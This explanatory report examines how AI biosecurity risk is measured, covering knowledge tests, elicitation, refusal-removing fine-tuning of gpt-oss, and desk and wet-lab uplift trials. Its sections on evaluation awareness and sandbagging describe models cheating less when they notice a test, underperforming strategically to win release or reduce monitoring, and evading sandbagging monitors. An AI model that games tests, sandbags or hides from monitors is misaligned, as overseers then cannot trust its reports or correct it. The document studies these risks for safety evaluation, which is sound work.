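SecureBio no longer relies on knowledge tests alone. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, say the organisation shifted from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether the model meaningfully expands what people could do to cause harm. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio examined a later OpenAI model using three approaches, one of which was a set of four knowledge tests.

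### What a judge can say

GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT. A judge can conclude that the model chose the answers virologists had agreed on more often than any expert SecureBio tested, on problems that non-experts couldn't solve by searching. Ignorance of practical virology is therefore no longer a reason to think the model harmless. A developer that justified releasing earlier models without special safeguards by saying those models didn't know enough needs a different argument for GPT-5.5.

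A model's score on a knowledge test can't establish whether beginners would succeed more often with the model than without it, how much more often, or which kind of user would gain most. No one attempts a task in the test, and there is no comparison group. Answering those questions requires an uplift study.

A developer's claim that its new model scores no higher than the last one is some evidence that little has changed if the old model scored well below the maximum and the testers drew out both models' full abilities. Strong models were already near the top of WMDP in 2025, so on that test the claim would be true of almost any new model, including a much more dangerous one.

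## Making sure a low score means a lack of ability

A model may fail a dangerous-capability test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it too little time, withheld a tool it needed or tested a version that refuses to answer. The score looks the same in every case. A developer that wants to rule out a danger therefore has to show that it tried hard to get the model's best performance, a process known as elicitation.

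### Why a score is a lower bound

If a model solves 30% of a set of tasks in a fair test, someone with better prompts, more tools or extra training may get it to solve more. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) therefore recommends treating any measured dangerous capability as a lower bound. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further, arguing that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the most a model can do.

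The lower bound applies only to the model's own ability, so novices using the model may do worse than it does alone. A score can also overstate ability if answers have leaked or if the model breaks the test's rules, as agents sometimes do in timed tasks.

Taken literally, the argument about upper bounds means that nobody can ever rule anything out. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes a more practical standard, that testers should put in about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would. The paper acknowledges that there is always some way to improve a model's performance and that the right amount of effort remains an open question. Still, testers who use this standard can make a claim that others can check, that an attacker with stated skills, tools and money could not get the model to do the task.

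Developers can allow for later improvements with a safety buffer. If a company would add safeguards at a score of 60% and expects new tools and prompts to add up to 15 points over the next year, it should stop treating the danger as ruled out once a model scores 45%. The buffer can be smaller if the company keeps testing after release and can still tighten its safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, gave one company only 25% for explaining how it allowed for such gains. The reviewers wanted to know which improvements the company had tried and how it had forecast later ones.

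### Choices that move the score

A model's score can depend more on which version is tested than on anything else. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss on questions about biological threats that required long written answers. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After training that removed the refusals and made it better at biology, the model beat the expert baseline of about 20%.

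Developers often keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, without refusals or other safeguards, for this kind of test. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 states that its results come from the final version with safeguards unless it specifies otherwise. That default is suitable for testing safeguards but not underlying ability, and Anthropic used a helpful-only version for automated tests on known chemical and biological weapons. A credible report names the version behind each result and gives its refusal rate. If the testers used an earlier snapshot, the report should explain why the final model would do no better.

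Tools include web search, specialist software and the "scaffold", the program around a model that lets it run commands, keep notes or divide up work. A model that lacks a fact may be able to look it up, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they gave their filtered models the relevant passage. But a model may not use its tools well. In the cyber tests by Wallace and colleagues, the model did not try to browse the web 74% of the time, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. A report should therefore list the tools, how often the model used them, and any websites the testers blocked. Blocking a site is reasonable when it contains the answers.

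The token budget limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model can read and write during a test, including its reasoning. If the budget is too small, the model may run out partway through a task it could have finished. Readers need to know the limit, the reasoning setting, how many attempts reached the limit, and the scores at several budgets. If the score levels off well before the limit, more tokens probably wouldn't have helped, but a score that is still rising at the limit can't rule out that the model has the ability.

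Extra training in the domain matters most when attackers can get the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The report should describe the training data and computing power used, and give scores on tasks kept out of the training. A developer that skips this training should explain why attackers could not do it either, for example because the weights are secret and customers cannot train the model.

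### How retries change a low score

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is 65%. Researchers call the share of tasks a model solves at least once in *k* attempts "pass@*k*". Here pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is 65%, so a developer that published only pass@1 would make the model look much less useful to a patient attacker than it is.

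The higher figure matters when the user can recognise success. Someone attacking a copy of a program on their own computer can see whether an attempt worked, discard the failures and run hundreds more. If a beginner gets ten different explanations for a failed experiment, there is a 65% chance that at least one is right, but a beginner who can't judge between them and picks at random has only a 10% chance of choosing correctly. Testing all ten at the bench would take 30 weeks if each trial took three weeks.

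The calculation also assumes the model has the same chance of success on every task. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the others also averages 10%, but more attempts won't raise its score. Real models fall somewhere in between, so testers should measure the effect of retries where they can. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to gpt-oss's results on professional-level hacking exercises and estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of them. A model with a 10% chance on every attempt at every exercise would need only 14. The researchers thought 367 attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced group working offline, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

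Evaluators also need repeated attempts to show that a success rate is low. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, an attacker who made ten more attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. After a hundred failures out of a hundred, the upper limit falls to 3%. A report should therefore state how many attempts the model made at each task, and whether the score is an average or counts a task as solved after one success.

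### Training a model towards its worst case

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Developers of earlier open-weight models had typically reported how often those models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI thought this missed the main danger. Attackers could train the model to stop refusing, then train it to be better at causing harm, and OpenAI could do little about it after release. The researchers therefore did this training themselves and tested the result before OpenAI decided whether to release the model. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

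They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from specialist datasets, including WMDP. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

To see how dangerous gpt-oss could become, the researchers compared the trained model with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold. They also compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, open-weight models that attackers could already download, to see how much danger its release would add.

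In biology, the training substantially improved many scores, partly because the model stopped refusing. But it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own tests, by one point. On four outside tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created training data to address that weakness.

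The training made almost no difference on the cyberattack tests. The gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, mistakes with tools and giving up too soon, rather than gaps in security knowledge. The researchers also tried other ways to raise the scores, such as having the model choose among several next steps, but none added more than four percentage points.

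Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead. The results cover models as of August 2025 and can't be used to rule out dangerous uplift from any current model.

The method is still useful, and some of its flaws overstate the danger. The researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. Training on questions similar to those in a test can also inflate the score, which makes a low score afterwards more convincing. Other flaws could have hidden some of the danger, because an attacker might do better than the researchers, who used small training sets and simple scaffolds and did not restore the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

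### When a model recognises the test

Good tools and extra training may not be enough to show what a model can do if it behaves differently in tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), whose authors include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, this can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it knows testers are watching, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

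The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI reran more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests for deception and sabotage, found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because of these high rates, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo did not consider Astra's low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

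Models can also recognise tests without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six models studied, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. In tests that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5, the UK AI Security Institute asked the model to tell real usage data from synthetic copies. The model was right 95% of the time, but it mentioned the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of the institute's main test runs. If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed.

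The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models sometimes said they were in a test, but saying so had little effect on what they did. Newer models may differ. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added a line to a task telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

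Anthropic's own figures also show evaluation awareness increasing. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company found internal signs that awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of its behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

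All these figures come from studies of how models behave rather than what they can do. A model that cheats less when it recognises a test isn't necessarily hiding a skill. None of these studies measured whether models do worse on dangerous tasks when they recognise a test, which we would need to know to judge whether a low score rules out a dangerous ability.

### Deliberate underperformance

Researchers call a model's concealment of its true capabilities "sandbagging". According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report suggests that a model might sandbag strategically, for instance to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. A person could also instruct or train a model to underperform.

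*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) points out that developers could accidentally make a model score below its ability. Unlearning may suppress a dangerous ability without removing it. Training against refusals may stop a model from refusing, but it may still give poor answers. A helpful-only version can therefore have a refusal rate near zero and still not show its full ability.

Anthropic used a model to check 850 transcripts from Opus 5's dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging, and the model flagged 18 as suspicious. In 16 of them, Opus 5 had found a way to score more points but declined because it considered this cheating or contrary to the purpose of the task. Anthropic called the audit "lightweight" and saw no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results.

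An audit like this depends on the model leaving signs of underperformance in its reasoning or answers. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform when instructed to without being caught by monitors designed to detect it. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company stresses that such findings come largely from tests in which it pushed the model to evade monitoring. They don't show that Astra underperforms on its own initiative, but they do make clean transcripts weaker evidence of full effort from a model like Astra than from one that can't hide underperformance.

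Researchers are also working on methods that don't rely on the model's written reasoning. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), detectors that read a model's internal activity work better on some models than on others and generalise poorly across types of deception. Other researchers build "password-locked" models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, and test whether prompts or further training can recover it. Worst-case training may also help against sandbagging, because it rewards the model for showing what it can do. Comparing related scores takes less work. If a model is excellent at general biology but unexpectedly poor at the dangerous parts, evaluators should find an explanation, such as filtered training data, before they accept the low score.

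### Checklist for a claimed rule-out

Developers still rely on rule-outs for their strongest models. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, partly because the model still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier one. A reader can put these questions to a claim of that kind:

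1. **Which attacker does it cover?** A rule-out for novices using a public chatbot does not cover a group that has the model's weights.
2. **Which version did the testers use, and how often did it refuse?** Without this information, a low score may only show that the model was unwilling to answer.
3. **Did more tools, tokens, attempts or training still raise the score when the testers stopped?** If so, or if the report gives results for only one setting, the model's limit is unknown.
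4. **Is the gap below the threshold larger than the margin of error plus the likely gains from better elicitation?** If not, the developer should say that it cannot rule the ability out.
5. **How did the testers check for deliberate underperformance?** Reading the model's reasoning is not enough if the model can hide it.
6. **When will the developer test again?** A rule-out becomes less reliable as users find new ways to improve the model, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

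## Trials with people at a desk

In a desk trial, the simplest kind of uplift trial, participants write a plan or answer questions, some with an AI system and some without, and graders compare their work. Participants don't handle cultures or chemicals, which makes the trial cheap and safe enough to run before a release but limits what it can prove.

### How to design a trial

Participants should resemble the attacker in the threat model. OpenAI recruited students for the study in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), but they were more educated and experienced than planned, with a median age of 25, so OpenAI did not draw strong conclusions about students in general. Results from the comparison group often reveal a mismatch, since supposed novices who do well without AI probably aren't novices. Some attackers are impossible to recruit. One of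 Anthropic's thresholds for Claude Opus 4.5 concerned raising a second-tier state weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one, and Anthropic admitted that its understanding of such actors was limited.

Researchers should assign the AI system at random, because people who choose it for themselves may already be better at using it. Random assignment balances the groups only on average, though. If six of eighteen participants have laboratory experience and researchers split them all into two groups of nine, there is a 13% chance that one group gets at least five of the six. Researchers can prevent this by randomizing experienced and inexperienced people separately, or by having each person do some tasks with AI and others without. Readers should also check whether the researchers assigned individuals or teams. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton,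 Lucas and Guest (2024) assigned teams of three, so the 36 people in their main comparison produced only 12 plans.

People in the comparison group can end up using AI, because search engines put AI-written summaries above their results and anyone can open a chatbot on a phone. Suppose 20% of people succeed without AI and 50% with it, but a third of the comparison group secretly uses a chatbot. That group's success rate rises to 30% and the apparent risk ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.7, which makes a dangerous model look safer. Warning signs include answers that read like a chatbot's and scores that fall into two clusters.

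OpenAI confiscated its expert participants' phones and had a proctor watch their screens. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had the comparison group search Google with AI summaries turned off. They logged all model use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They paid most of the people who did written tasks by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. This removed a reason to cheat, but it may also have given participants less reason to try hard than a real attacker would have.

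The measured effect also shrinks when people who have the AI system don't use it. Some of OpenAI's participants had access to the model but never used it. Analysts should still count such people in the AI group, because dropping them would leave the more enthusiastic participants. They should also report how much each person used the model.

A trial that is too short can overstate or understate how much AI helps. If AI only makes people faster, a short trial will show a gain that would vanish once the comparison group caught up. A short trial will also miss any benefit that appears only after days of back and forth with the model. Zhang and colleagues checked whether time limits had distorted their results by asking participants for their best guess every 30 minutes. Scores without AI stayed largely flat, while scores with AI kept rising on most sets of tasks, so a little more time probably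 wouldn't have closed the gap.

Graders should not know which answers came from the AI group, and they need a rubric that lists what a workable answer must contain. Hiding the labels doesn't help much if graders can guess the group from the text. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with AI were about 38 words longer and more often contained step-by-step lists. OpenAI also saw longer answers from the AI group, and suggested that models write down everything relevant, while people searching the web may leave out details they found and thought important. A rubric that gives a point for each detail would then favor the AI group because its answers are longer. Researchers can check whether longer answers score higher within each group, or have graders count fatal errors, which extra text can't offset.

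The published result should give the size of the effect and an interval around it, because readers can't tell from "not significant" alone whether the effect was small or the trial had too few people. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and people with AI score 30 points higher on average. With nine people in each group, the 95% interval runs from 10 to 50 points. With fifty in each, it runs from 22 to 38. The interval should also be allowed to extend below zero, since AI might lower people's scores. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

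### Two early studies that found little

Mouton and colleagues at RAND tested two unnamed language models from summer 2023. They wrote four scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult and one about a private military company, and had three teams play the attackers in each. One team had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet and one of the models. Each team had seven weeks to write an attack plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

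Four biologists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 to 9 for feasibility, discussed their disagreements and scored them again. Each plan's viability score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, which lowers the score of a plan that is good on only one side. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was √(4.50 × 1.25), or 2.37, compared with 2.88 for an ordinary average.

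Teams without AI averaged 3.52 and teams with AI averaged 3.30. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out. The published team scores imply a 95% interval for the effect of AI from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The trial's statistical power, its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size, was only about 50% for a one-point gain. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what the models could assist with. Twelve plans are weak evidence for that conclusion, although the study does make it unlikely that those models provided a very large benefit.

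The models' refusals also complicate the result. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google, so the trial partly measured the safeguards. Mouton and colleagues then added a team skilled at getting round safeguards, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. But the team's biology score came mainly from careful reading of published research. The graders also didn't formally discuss its plan, a step that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Two further teams, with little knowledge of biology or language models, wrote the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans despite having AI. A team's make-up seemed to matter more than its access to a model, and with so few teams, differences in make-up could easily hide an effect of the AI.

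OpenAI tested individuals instead, which gave it many more data points. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half of each group also had GPT-4. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five tasks covering the stages from choosing an agent to releasing it. Each task concerned a different agent, so that no participant would learn a complete process. Participants had up to five hours and typically took about three.

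Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. This doesn't show that experts benefit more from AI, because the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard one. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'.

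OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. It had compared several measures across five tasks and two groups, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. OpenAI therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 25 people in each arm, a one-sided test at 5% has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. To have the same chance after correcting for ten comparisons, the difference has to be about one standard deviation, a very large effect.

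OpenAI said in a footnote that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed total accuracy alone. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that critics objected mainly to the statistical correction for testing several measures. This correction is a standard way to limit false positives, but OpenAI acknowledged that missing a real danger may be worse. Researchers can avoid the dispute by naming one main measure before they see any data.

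Walsh also criticised the scoring. A participant who missed an early step got no accuracy points for later ones, so someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. The rule makes sense if the early step is essential, since a real attempt would fail there. But the score doesn't show how close a person came, and an attacker who discovered the mistake could fix it. Graders could record both the strict score and the step at which each plan failed.

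Both studies are now history. They used models from 2023, and neither null result says much about a current system.

### Anthropic's planning and virology trials

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a trial of bioweapon-acquisition planning, the one whose threshold Epoch AI questioned. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), contractors worked in groups of 8 to 10 and had up to two days to draft a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, while the AI group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Removing the safeguards avoided the problem RAND had with refusals, and outside grading meant that Anthropic didn't grade the trial of its own product.

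In a post quoted by AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic reported that people with access to Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors. Groups this small can reveal a large effect but can't measure it precisely. With nine people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.4 standard deviations.

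Anthropic's threshold was for the group using the model to score five times the comparison group's 25%. If the highest possible score was 100%, the ratio between the two scores couldn't exceed 4, so the threshold couldn't be reached. A harder rubric that cut the comparison group's score to 10% would have raised the maximum ratio to 10 without any change in the model. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* quotes a reply that this metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out" and was one of several measures. The ratio also compares scores, not chances of success. A plan that earns half the marks doesn't have a 50% chance of working, because the missing half may include an essential step.

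Anthropic's later virology trials also counted critical errors, which are closer to what would stop an attacker. In the trial for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), participants scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than with earlier models, but they still made enough that their protocols would not have worked. Anthropic concluded that the model was below its next threshold, but said the case was less clear than it would have liked.

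According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, participants using that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 27% for the comparison group to 68% for Mythos Preview in an agentic set-up, where the model works through many steps with tools.

One critical failure could be enough to ruin a project, but an average of 4.3 per plan doesn't show how many plans had none. If failures occurred independently and followed a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the share of plans with no critical failures would be e^(−6.6), or 0.14%, with Opus 4.6 and e^(−4.3), or 1.4%, with Mythos Preview. A fall of about a third in the average would then mean a tenfold rise in such plans. Real failures probably cluster in the weaker plans, so the true shares could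 be higher. Anyone judging such a trial should ask for the number of plans with no critical failures as well as the average.

### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

Zhang and colleagues, most of them from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, published a broader trial in February 2026. Earlier trials had usually tested one model on one kind of task. In this one, participants worked on eight sets of tasks, all on a computer, and could switch between several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

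The trial had two small cohorts. In the first, ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered questions from six tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), over two months. Each person alternated between working with and without AI. In the second, 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did longer coding and design tasks, the longest of which allowed 13 hours. The researchers assigned each of these people to one condition.

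Overall, accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Going from 5% to 17% multiplies the odds by about 3.9, close to the published figure given the rounding, but multiplies accuracy by only about 3.4. The two ratios are fairly close here because success is rare, and they would differ much more on easier tasks.

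| Task | Without AI | With AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | Experts 22.2% |
| Working with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | Experts 31.0%; models alone 41.1% on average |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, the long virology task, the difference was not significant. All participants in that task received the main scientific paper they needed, so the comparison group didn't have to search for it. The researchers think this explains the lack of a significant gain. If they are right, much of the benefit on the other tasks may have come from AI helping people find information. The instructions for the virology task also left out part of it by mistake, so its result is less reliable than the others.

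The novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. On the fourth, which covered molecular biology methods, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices 25.3%. The comparison favored the novices, because they had up to an hour and a half for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

Models working alone often beat the novices they were helping. On the molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of people using them. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some participants were apparently overruling correct answers. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, on which people with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found questions from that test posted online, so the group's lead may not be real.

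Zhang and colleagues also reported that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, and concluded that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. Their evidence is mostly that participants didn't complain in their notes, and many of the questions concerned methods that ordinary researchers use. On the long virology task, two of the four models tested alone refused most or all of the prompts.

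This result is arguably not dangerous, because 17% is still a low score and participants were poor at judging which answers to distrust. When participants with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

The average was low partly because the questions were hard and the researchers marked them strictly. Even the experts did badly on the VCT, which used all-or-nothing marking. Participants with AI also did better on a more lenient measure, which counts how many statements a person would have to add or remove to reach the right answer. The models alone scored higher than participants with AI on most tests, so the same novices could have done better by trusting the models more. The 17% comes from these people using models from 2025, and better models or more practised users would probably raise it.

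Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that AI made the novices in their trial much better at answering hard biology questions. The evidence that it would do the same for novices in general is weaker, because only ten people answered the questions in six of the eight sets, and some participants had already worked on testing language models. The researchers also suggest that AI may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, but their trial can't establish this because nobody did any laboratory work. They acknowledge that the effect in a laboratory remains an open question.

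### What a good written plan proves

A high grade means experts who read the plan thought it would work. It doesn't show that the person who wrote the plan could carry it out, or that the experts were right. Mouton and colleagues expected the laboratory work to be harder than the planning. OpenAI found that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips for dangerous agents were already easy to find online. Because bioterrorism is rare, it inferred that the more likely obstacle was something else, such as laboratory access or expertise. That inference is plausible, but attacks may also be rare because few people want to commit them.

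How strong a plan is as evidence depends on the step it covers. Planning how to acquire materials involves a lot of research and paperwork, so a desk trial is fairly close to the real activity, although it doesn't show whether a supplier would fill the order. Writing a protocol for growing a virus is much less like growing one.

A bad plan is somewhat better evidence than a good one. People who still produce plans with fatal errors despite a model's full help would probably fail if they followed those plans as written. But real attackers can revise a plan when something goes wrong, and ask the model why it went wrong. Participants in a desk trial don't run experiments, so the trial can't measure how much the model helps people recover when one fails. It may therefore understate the danger as well as overstate it.

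Adding people to a test doesn't necessarily make it valid. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews with experts about the use of human studies in AI safety and ethics. Several complained that automated benchmarks do a poor job of capturing what harm to people means in practice, and one said that benchmarks have no construct validity. The experts valued human studies as evidence of AI's actual effects, but one said that the studies policymakers need don't exist yet. A desk trial partly meets that need because it measures an effect on people. But a trial that measures writing has its own validity problem when the claim is about making a weapon. Epoch AI concluded that answering the strongest sceptics would probably require trials where people do the physical work.

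## Laboratory trials: can a novice do the work with AI help?

In a wet-lab trial, people grow cells, assemble DNA or do other physical laboratory work, and researchers test what they made. The non-profit research group Active Site ran the largest published trial so far in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial found no significant difference between novices who had AI models and novices who had only the internet. One of those models, OpenAI's o3, had outscored 94% of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

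### How the Active Site trial worked

Active Site recruited 153 people who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological science. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups took a four-hour course on using language models, then had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks.

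The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) were off, which removed one source of refusals. For the comparison group, Active Site blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, including the AI summaries in search engines. These participants could read online forums but not post questions. Four of the 76 later admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change any conclusion.

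The participants attempted five harmless tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was measuring tiny volumes of liquid with a pipette. The three "core" tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA into small rings called plasmids (cloning), and producing a harmless virus that can't replicate on its own. The last was measuring an amount of RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no method, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

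Active Site kept the tasks biologically unconnected for safety. It supplied the plasmids for virus production, so participants didn't depend on DNA they had assembled themselves. They also didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory. The trial came closer to an end-to-end task trial than any desk study, but it left out steps at which a real attacker could fail.

Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who assessed their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together. Instruments then counted living cells or read DNA sequences. This avoids a problem with desk trials, where graders may recognise a chatbot's style. Active Site also registered in advance that its main measure would be whether a participant completed all three core tasks. It later cut the required virus yield to a fifth of the original figure because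 participants had too little plasmid to reach it, but did so before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group.

### What the participants achieved

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.76).

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
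| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Cell culture gave the clearest sign of a benefit. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). That result is less secure than it looks, because people may have stopped attending when the work was going badly, and because the researchers tested five tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction would raise the P value to about 0.13, but Hong and colleagues considered a correction too conservative because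 each task involves a separate skill.

The results also confirm that success at one step predicts success at the next. In the internet group, 6.6% of participants completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the AI group. In its own summary of the trial, Active Site describes the chance of completing all three as the product of the chances for each, but multiplying the overall rates gives only 1.2% and 2.0%. Part of the gap comes from a rule that participants had to keep cells alive before they could attempt virus production. Much of the rest probably comes from the same capable people succeeding at all three tasks.

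### Why the trial could have missed a real effect

A trial's statistical power depends on how many people take part and how often they succeed. The planners estimated from pilot simulations that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give the trial a 90% chance of a significant result.

Those estimates imply about 14 successes without AI and 31 with it, but the trial produced five and four. Biologists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, had predicted success rates of 12% and 27%, which were also much too high. The largest errors were in cloning and virus production. The planners had assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would succeed at cloning, but 18% did.

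With so few successes, one or two people could change the result. The internet group had five successes, so the AI group would have needed 13, a success rate about 2.6 times as high, for the difference to reach the usual 5% significance level. If AI had truly doubled the rate, about ten people in the AI group would have succeeded on average, and the difference would usually not have been significant.

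Hong and colleagues calculated that, given the 6.6% success rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (an odds ratio of 2), which would raise the rate to about 12.3%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, a trial would need roughly 315 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had.

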